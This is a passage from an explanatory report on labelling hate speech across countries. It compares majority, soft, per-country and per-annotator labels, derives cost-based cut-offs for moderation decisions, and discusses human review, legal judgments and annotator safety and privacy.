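The ensemble, multi-label and multi-task models each take a majority vote of their predicted verdicts. Measured against the real majority labels, the multi-task model had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the majority-label classifier, 56.9 for the multi-label model and 53.5 for the ensemble. The ensemble did worst because each of its classifiers is trained only on the posts one annotator labelled. The multi-task model's shared network lets it learn about language from all the annotators' posts, and it learns how strict each annotator is from the posts that person labelled.

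The variance among the multi-task model's predicted votes tracked real disagreement between annotators better than the majority-label classifier's confidence did. This variance was also higher on average when the model was wrong (0.170) than when it was right (0.049).

The results probably differ from those on HateXplain because the Gab dataset has more data per annotator. Its 18 annotators labeled about 4,800 posts each, while some of the HateXplain annotators in the model had as few as 50 training posts. *Dealing with Disagreements* also applied the method to an emotion dataset where many annotators had labeled few items, and the multi-task model did worse than the baseline on four of six emotions. It did better than the baseline on four of six when the data included only annotators who had labeled more than 1,000 items.

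How the models combine predictions may also matter. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged probabilities and describe this as the original method, but *Dealing with Disagreements* counts predicted votes. They acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority views even if the individual outputs reflect them.

Training per-annotator models also requires a record of who cast each vote. In the tweet dataset that Xu, Theune and Braun used, five anonymous people from a group of 20 judged each tweet. An ensemble of separately trained classifiers predicted the vote shares worse than a single classifier trained on soft labels, with a cross-entropy of 0.97 against 0.76. The researchers think this was because no classifier in the ensemble was trained consistently on one person's votes.

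Grouping annotators is one way to deal with sparse data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains on the groups instead of on individuals. On hate speech in 13 languages, most of them African, a multi-task model trained this way had a higher macro-F1 than majority-vote training in every language except Twi, where the two were almost equal. Some of the gaps are suspiciously large. For Zulu, the multi-task model scored 89.7 and majority-vote training scored 21.0, which is low enough to suggest that training on the majority labels failed.

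CREHate's annotators also labeled too few posts each to train a model with a separate output for each annotator. A model with one output per country would have far more data for each output, because the annotators from each country cast 7,900 votes in total.

### Jury learning

Predicting each person's or group's labels separately lets users decide afterwards whose views count. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, is designed for this. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, it models every annotator, and the user sets how much weight each demographic group gets in a prediction.

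Suppose the model predicts that 90% of Australian annotators and 30% of Singaporean annotators would call a post hate. The expected "hate" share is 0.78 for a jury of four Australians and one Singaporean, and 0.42 for a jury of one Australian and four Singaporeans. Changing the jury changes the verdict without retraining the model, whereas a classifier trained on a pooled label has one country mix built in.

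Jury learning makes the choice of weights visible, but doesn't help anyone choose them. The jurors' votes are also only predictions, so a jury can include a group that the model has almost no data on. Muhumuza and colleagues didn't test jury learning because HateXplain lacks the demographic information it requires. They suggest testing it next on a dataset that has that information.

### Giving the model a nationality

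A simpler approach is to tell the classifier which country's label to predict. In *CReHate*, an early version of the CREHate study with 980 posts, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) put a country code in front of each post. Each post appeared five times in the data, once with each country's code and majority label.

The researchers first trained each of seven language models on the older, mostly American collection that the posts came from, then continued training with the country codes. The table gives the models' average accuracy against each country's majority labels.

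| Training | US | Australia | UK | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older collection only | 77.7% | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| Continued with country codes | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 77.5% |

A single model with country codes did about as well as separate models for each of the five countries. In four countries, the two approaches' averages were within half a point of each other. The Australian average is unclear because one of its figures, 91.6%, is about ten points above the rest and looks like a misprint. A single model takes fewer resources to build and maintain.

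But these results don't show that the country codes taught the models anything about countries. The older collection labels posts as offensive and records which group they target, while the new annotators judged whether posts were hate speech, so any further training on the new labels could have improved accuracy in all five countries. The results don't include a comparison with a model that continued training on the same posts with pooled labels and no codes. Accuracy also rose less for Singapore than for the United States, so the gap between them grew from 2.3 to 3.9 points. The less stable Singaporean majorities may account for some of that increase.

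Other experiments with nationality are mostly about irony. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the McMaster University team at LeWiDi-2025, which found nationality and ethnicity especially useful, also warned about the limits of relying on such features. Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, improved their system's scores on three datasets by adding annotator information and training directly on the competition's metrics. Both changes contributed, so the improvement can't be credited to demographics alone.

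EPIC, the English Perspectivist Irony Corpus, was designed for this kind of question. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) describes it as 3,000 posts with replies from Twitter and Reddit, collected from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 15 people from each country, 74 in total, judged whether the replies were ironic. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), they disagreed on 66% of the items.

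A classifier can learn about each country from EPIC without a country label for every post. A typical item has five votes, or about one per country, which is too few to form a soft label for any one country. But each country contributed roughly 2,800 votes in total, and a model given the annotator's nationality with each vote can learn from all of them. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) uses EPIC to test a related method, in which the model learns a numerical profile for each annotator.

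A country code is most useful if it changes the model's scores for particular posts. If it only raises or lowers scores overall, a different cut-off for each country would have the same effect. For a slur that only Australians recognise, the model has to learn how to treat that word when it appears with the Australian code, and a dataset of 1,580 posts may contain the word once or never.

This may be why demographic information has mixed results. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) reports that this information improves hate-speech classifiers in some settings and acts as noise in others, depending on the data and the model. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues) sends each input to different parts of a network according to the annotator's demographics. It did especially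 well on datasets with a lot of disagreement, where there is more for demographics to explain.

### The missing comparison between countries

No published experiment seems to have trained classifiers on both majority and soft labels from the same multi-country hate-speech votes and scored them for each country. The country-code experiment used only majority labels. van Raalte's (2024) master's thesis, *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning*, compared both kinds of label on hate speech, but scored the results by annotators' age, gender and race, not country. Classifiers trained on soft labels showed less bias against some groups on two fairness measures, but were no more accurate overall.

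Classifiers trained on pooled majority labels and on pooled soft labels were about equally accurate on HateXplain, and they probably would be if scored against each country's majority labels. The soft-label classifier would probably be closer to each country's vote shares on most posts, because most disagreement is within countries and majority labels don't record it. Neither would do well on posts where the vote differs sharply between countries, because both give a single output for everyone.

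A model that predicts a soft label for each country should do best on those posts if it has enough training examples. The evidence for this is weaker, since it rests on the calculation of targets above and on results from irony detection. Because countries differ little on average, the improvement might not show up in a score for the whole dataset.

CREHate already contains the votes needed for a direct test. Researchers could train four classifiers, one for each combination of pooled or country labels with majority-vote or soft labels, and compare their predictions with each country's votes on posts they hadn't seen. The main obstacle is the small number of posts. If a fifth of the 1,580 went into the test set, the countries would have split three to two on only about 58 of them. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many different test sets, and even then a modest advantage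 on those posts could be hard to distinguish from chance.

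## From a label to a moderation decision

A platform can remove a post, limit who sees it, send it to a human moderator or leave it up. A majority label already includes a cut-off, since a post is labelled "hate" only if more than half of the annotators vote for it. With a soft label, such as a 0.6 probability of hate, the platform still has to choose the probability above which it removes a post.

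### Choosing a cut-off

The cut-off should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let W be the cost of wrongly removing a harmless post, M the cost of leaving a hateful one up, and p the estimated probability that the post is hateful. Removing the post then costs (1 − p)W on average, and leaving it up costs pM. Removal is the cheaper choice when

pM > (1 − p)W, which means p > W/(W + M).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If wrongful removal is twice as bad (W = 2 and M = 1), the cut-off is 0.67. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another would call a post hate speech, and the platform uses these shares as p.

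| Estimate | p | Cost of removing | Cost of leaving up | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | remove |
| Second country | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | leave up |
| Pooled, equal weights | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | leave up |

If the platform uses a separate estimate for each country, it removes the post in the first country and leaves it up in the second. If it uses the pooled estimate, it leaves the post up in both, although four-fifths of people in the first country would call it hate. Swapping the weights on the two kinds of error lowers the cut-off to 0.33, and the platform then removes the post in both countries when it uses the pooled estimate.

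A milder action can suit the posts in between. If a warning screen carries a loss of 0.5 for a harmless post and 0.4 for a hateful one, it has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 0.45 and 0.79.

The cut-off also has to match the kind of label the classifier was trained on. If 60% of people would call a post hate, a classifier trained on soft labels should score it about 0.60, while one trained on majority labels from five-person panels should score it about 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.67, only the second classifier would flag the post for removal.

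### Where the costs come from

W and M are value judgments, but a platform can ask its users about them. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) had 68 people rate a fictional platform's decisions about tweets on a scale with no upper limit. After rescaling, the average rating was −28.1 for missing a hateful tweet and −16.7 for treating a harmless one as hateful. Correct decisions averaged 18.2 for hateful tweets and 36.3 for harmless ones.

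The platform is choosing between two outcomes, so the loss from a mistake should include the forgone benefit of the correct decision. A wrongful removal is then a drop from 36.3 to −16.7, or 53.0, and missing a hateful tweet is a drop of 46.3. This puts the cut-off at 53.0/(53.0 + 46.3), or 0.53. Counting only the mistakes themselves would lower it to 16.7/(16.7 + 28.1), or 0.37. Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished, but in their ratings a missed hateful tweet scored worse than a wrongful removal, which suggests the opposite.

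Companies change their cut-offs, sometimes for one region. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza as hate speech, in all languages. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, notes that this reduced the risk of missing harmful posts but made mistaken removals more likely. In terms of the formula, Meta raised M relative to W. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a change in the other direction. According to the announcement, quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, Meta's filters would need much higher confidence and would catch less harmful content, but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

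### What the probability refers to

One objection to the country example is that a vote share is not the probability that a post is hateful, so the platform has to decide what p means.

A platform with a written policy can define p as the probability that a trained reviewer would find a violation. The platform can check this prediction, but it needs labels from people who applied the policy.

The platform can also add up people's reactions without assuming there is a correct answer. Suppose leaving the post up harms each person who considers it hateful by an amount M, and removing it harms everyone else by W each. The same formula then applies, with p as the share of the audience who consider the post hateful. This explains the country example, but it works badly for small minorities. If a post attacks a group that makes up 5% of the audience and only its members object, the platform leaves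 the post up unless M is more than 19 times W.

The platform can instead require broad agreement, such as two-thirds of the public, before it removes a post. Small panels apply this rule unreliably. With five annotators, at least four must vote "hate" to reach two-thirds. If 60% of the public would call a post hate, the post doesn't meet the standard, but at least four of the five annotators will still vote "hate" about a third of the time.

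Perspective API, a free Google service, scores comments for toxicity, but the meaning of its scores is unclear. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive a text as toxic, which sounds like the share of readers who would find it toxic. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scores don't match how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how far annotators agree. Perspective's developers scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores were accurate for that dataset, a score of 0.67 would mean only about a 10% chance of toxicity on a site where 5% of comments are toxic.

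The scores also changed when Google retrained the model, and Google kept no public record of versions. In one re-test that Hartmann and colleagues describe, about 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved from non-toxic to toxic. A platform that kept its old cut-off would have moderated some texts differently without knowing it. The service closes at the end of 2026.

### One global rule or a rule for each country

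For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. They agreed that good moderation is consistent and takes context into account, but many thought these aims conflict at global scale. One moderator gave the example of an obscene word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Banning it everywhere imposes American norms, while allowing it leaves up posts that many people find misogynistic.

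A single global rule is the easiest to explain, and users everywhere can cite the same text when they appeal. But participants complained that Americans write most of the rules for users who mostly live elsewhere. People may also read the same rule differently. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025), ten Arab annotators judged each of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, both by Facebook's published standards and by their own opinion. Their understanding of the standards differed clearly from the way Facebook had applied them. Because the study covered only deleted posts, it can't show whether Facebook also left up posts that the annotators would have removed.

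Country-specific rules fit local usage better, but the platform then has to decide whether to apply the rules of the author's country, the reader's or the subject's. It can hide a post only from readers in the stricter country, but readers in the two countries then see different conversations. Reviewers handling an appeal also have to settle which country's rule applied.

National rules require staff and data in every country, and companies have little reason to pay for them in less profitable markets. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) cites a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, which had about 10% of its users. Hate-speech budgets may be divided differently, but companies could easily enforce national rules less carefully in poor countries than in rich ones.

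The strongest objection is that a soft label can hide hostility to a minority. If only 20% of a country's annotators label a post about a minority as hate speech, the soft label is 0.2 whether the words are harmless there or hostility to that minority is widespread. Only the first explanation is a reason to leave the post up. Davani and colleagues warn that a group's higher or lower tendency to call content offensive doesn't by itself mean that moderation policies should differ for that group. They also reject treating any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

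A compromise consistent with that warning is to keep one definition of hate speech and use local annotators to find out what words mean in each country, because country labels are better evidence of meaning than of what a platform should permit. For example, annotators in Pakistan and Britain could report whether the abbreviation of "Pakistani" is an insult in their country, and the platform would apply the same ban on ethnic slurs to both answers.

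### Sending contested posts to a person

Human review adds a third choice to the cut-off rule. If a review adds a loss of R and the reviewer always decides correctly, review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when p > R/M, and a lower expected loss than removing it when p < 1 − R/W. With W = 2, M = 1 and R = 0.25, the platform should review every post with p between 0.25 and 0.875. If R rises to 0.5, the range narrows to 0.5 to 0.75, and if R is above 0.67, review is never worthwhile.

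The number of posts in that range can be very large. Lammerts and colleagues used their survey ratings to test three older classifiers, counting only the drawbacks of mistakes and of review. The best policy sent 20 to 32% of posts to a person when the posts resembled the training data, and at least 98% when they came from a different dataset. When they also counted the benefit of correct decisions, almost no posts went to review. Reviewing every post on which people disagree isn't realistic either. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement on 85% of comments.

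*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) predicts disagreement separately from toxicity and lets moderators set how much disagreement triggers a review. Khurana and colleagues instead withhold the classifier's decision when its output is far from an estimate of how a crowd would vote. On hate speech, this did about as well as existing methods. The classifier's output and the crowd estimate can also match because both are evenly split, so the researchers tried adding the classifier's own uncertainty to the test.

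The calculation assumes that reviewers decide correctly, which is doubtful for these posts. A reviewer can look up a slur or read the rest of the conversation, and that settles disagreements caused by missing context. But if qualified reviewers disagree on principle and 60% of them would remove a post, the decision depends on who reviews it, and a second reviewer would reach a different decision on appeal 48% of the time.

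Moderators often lack the context they need and have only seconds to decide, according to Blackwell. Appeals help users more when the platform gives reasons for its decision. One participant said that TikTok users could appeal and still not learn which rule they had broken.

### Hateful and illegal

National law is a firmer reason than public opinion for moderating posts differently by country, but hate speech labels don't show what is illegal. In *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, Korre (2025) asked three experts with training in law or criminology whether each of 100 English-language posts about women and immigrants could be prosecuted under Greek, Italian and British law. All the posts came from a dataset in which they were already labeled hateful.

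| Law | All three said yes | Two said yes | One said yes | None said yes | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| UK | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

At least two experts considered a post prosecutable in only 19 to 25 cases out of 100. If the experts are right, a platform that treated "hate" labels as findings of illegality would be wrong about most of these posts. The platform may still remove lawful posts under its own rules.

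Because the same people judged the posts under all three laws, the differences between the rows don't come from the annotators' nationality. Korre reports that the Italian law overlooks gender, which put most of the posts outside its scope. But at least two experts considered more posts prosecutable under Italian law than under either of the other two, so the omission of gender can't explain the overall counts.

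Judging posts by law instead of opinion also didn't produce agreement. One post combined a call to deport people with a hashtag about building a wall. Two experts saw no clear racial motive, while the third considered the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border and judged the post prosecutable. Three experts reading laws in English translation can't establish how courts would rule, but their disagreement suggests that even legal labels should come with the individual votes.

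### Disagreement inside a targeted community

People targeted by a slur also disagree about how to moderate it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs, used against gay people, Black people and women, that some members of those groups have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. They chose 100 posts for each slur and recruited 21 annotators from the targeted communities. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would want it reported if the author did not.

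When the author was from the group, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. When the author was an outsider, it was 0.24 for the anti-gay slur, 0.25 for the misogynistic one and −0.06 for the anti-Black one. The last figure may be low partly because nearly all the annotators objected, since alpha can be low when almost every answer is the same. The annotators disagreed even though they were probably more alike than their communities as a whole, since they came from organisations for under-represented groups in AI research.

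The study also compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. For the anti-Black slur, the average gap was 0.42 when the post's author was Black and 0.14 otherwise. With fewer than ten annotators per post, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.14, but not one of 0.42. A cut-off applied to Perspective's scores would tend to remove posts by Black users that many Black annotators would leave up.

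A soft label for each assumed author would record this difference, but the platform usually doesn't know who the author is. Asking users to register their race or sexuality would itself be dangerous.

### Annotators' time, safety and privacy

Collecting votes from many countries takes a lot of people. At a median of 13 minutes each, D3CODE's participants spent more than 900 hours in total on their ratings. Korre's experts each needed much more time, about ten hours for 100 posts under three laws, including three hours to study the laws.

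Every additional vote also means another person reading the post. Lammerts and colleagues note that continuous exposure to harmful material can damage moderators' mental health, a harm their cut-offs don't account for. Recruiting from targeted groups makes the labels more informative, but it also means that people in those groups read more of the abuse aimed at them. Chance and colleagues gave annotators about two weeks, encouraged breaks and let them withdraw at any time. A project can also reduce exposure by starting with small panels and adding annotators only where the first votes split, though small panels will miss some contested posts.

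Detailed labels can also reveal how individuals voted. If a country's soft label is 1.0, anyone who knows who was on the panel knows every vote. Publishing individual votes with nationality, age and religion makes annotators easier to identify, especially if few people share the same combination. In a country that persecutes gay people, an annotator could be in danger for having called an anti-gay post hateful. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues did not collect sexual orientation, and they set recruitment quotas only for men and women because recording non-binary gender is unsafe in many countries.

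Dataset makers can protect annotators by replacing names with random codes, using broad age bands and giving sensitive details only to approved researchers. A code still links all of a person's votes. Removing the codes protects annotators better, but then nobody can train a per-annotator model or check whether someone votes consistently.

| Label | Keeps | Loses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | Most common verdict | Size of the split, differences between countries | Few votes needed, but a cut-off of 0.5 is built in |
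| Pooled soft | Overall share of "hate" votes | Differences between countries | More votes for a precise share, a cut-off to choose |
| Country majority | Each country's most common verdict | Dissent within countries | A panel in every country |
| Country soft | Share of "hate" votes in each country | Individual voting patterns, reasons | Larger panels in every country, some privacy risk |
| Individual votes with nationality | Everything needed to compute the labels above | Reasons, unless annotators write them down | Highest privacy risk, controlled access |
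| Verdict under a written rule or law | Whether annotators think the post breaks that rule | Personal opinion | Training or expert time |
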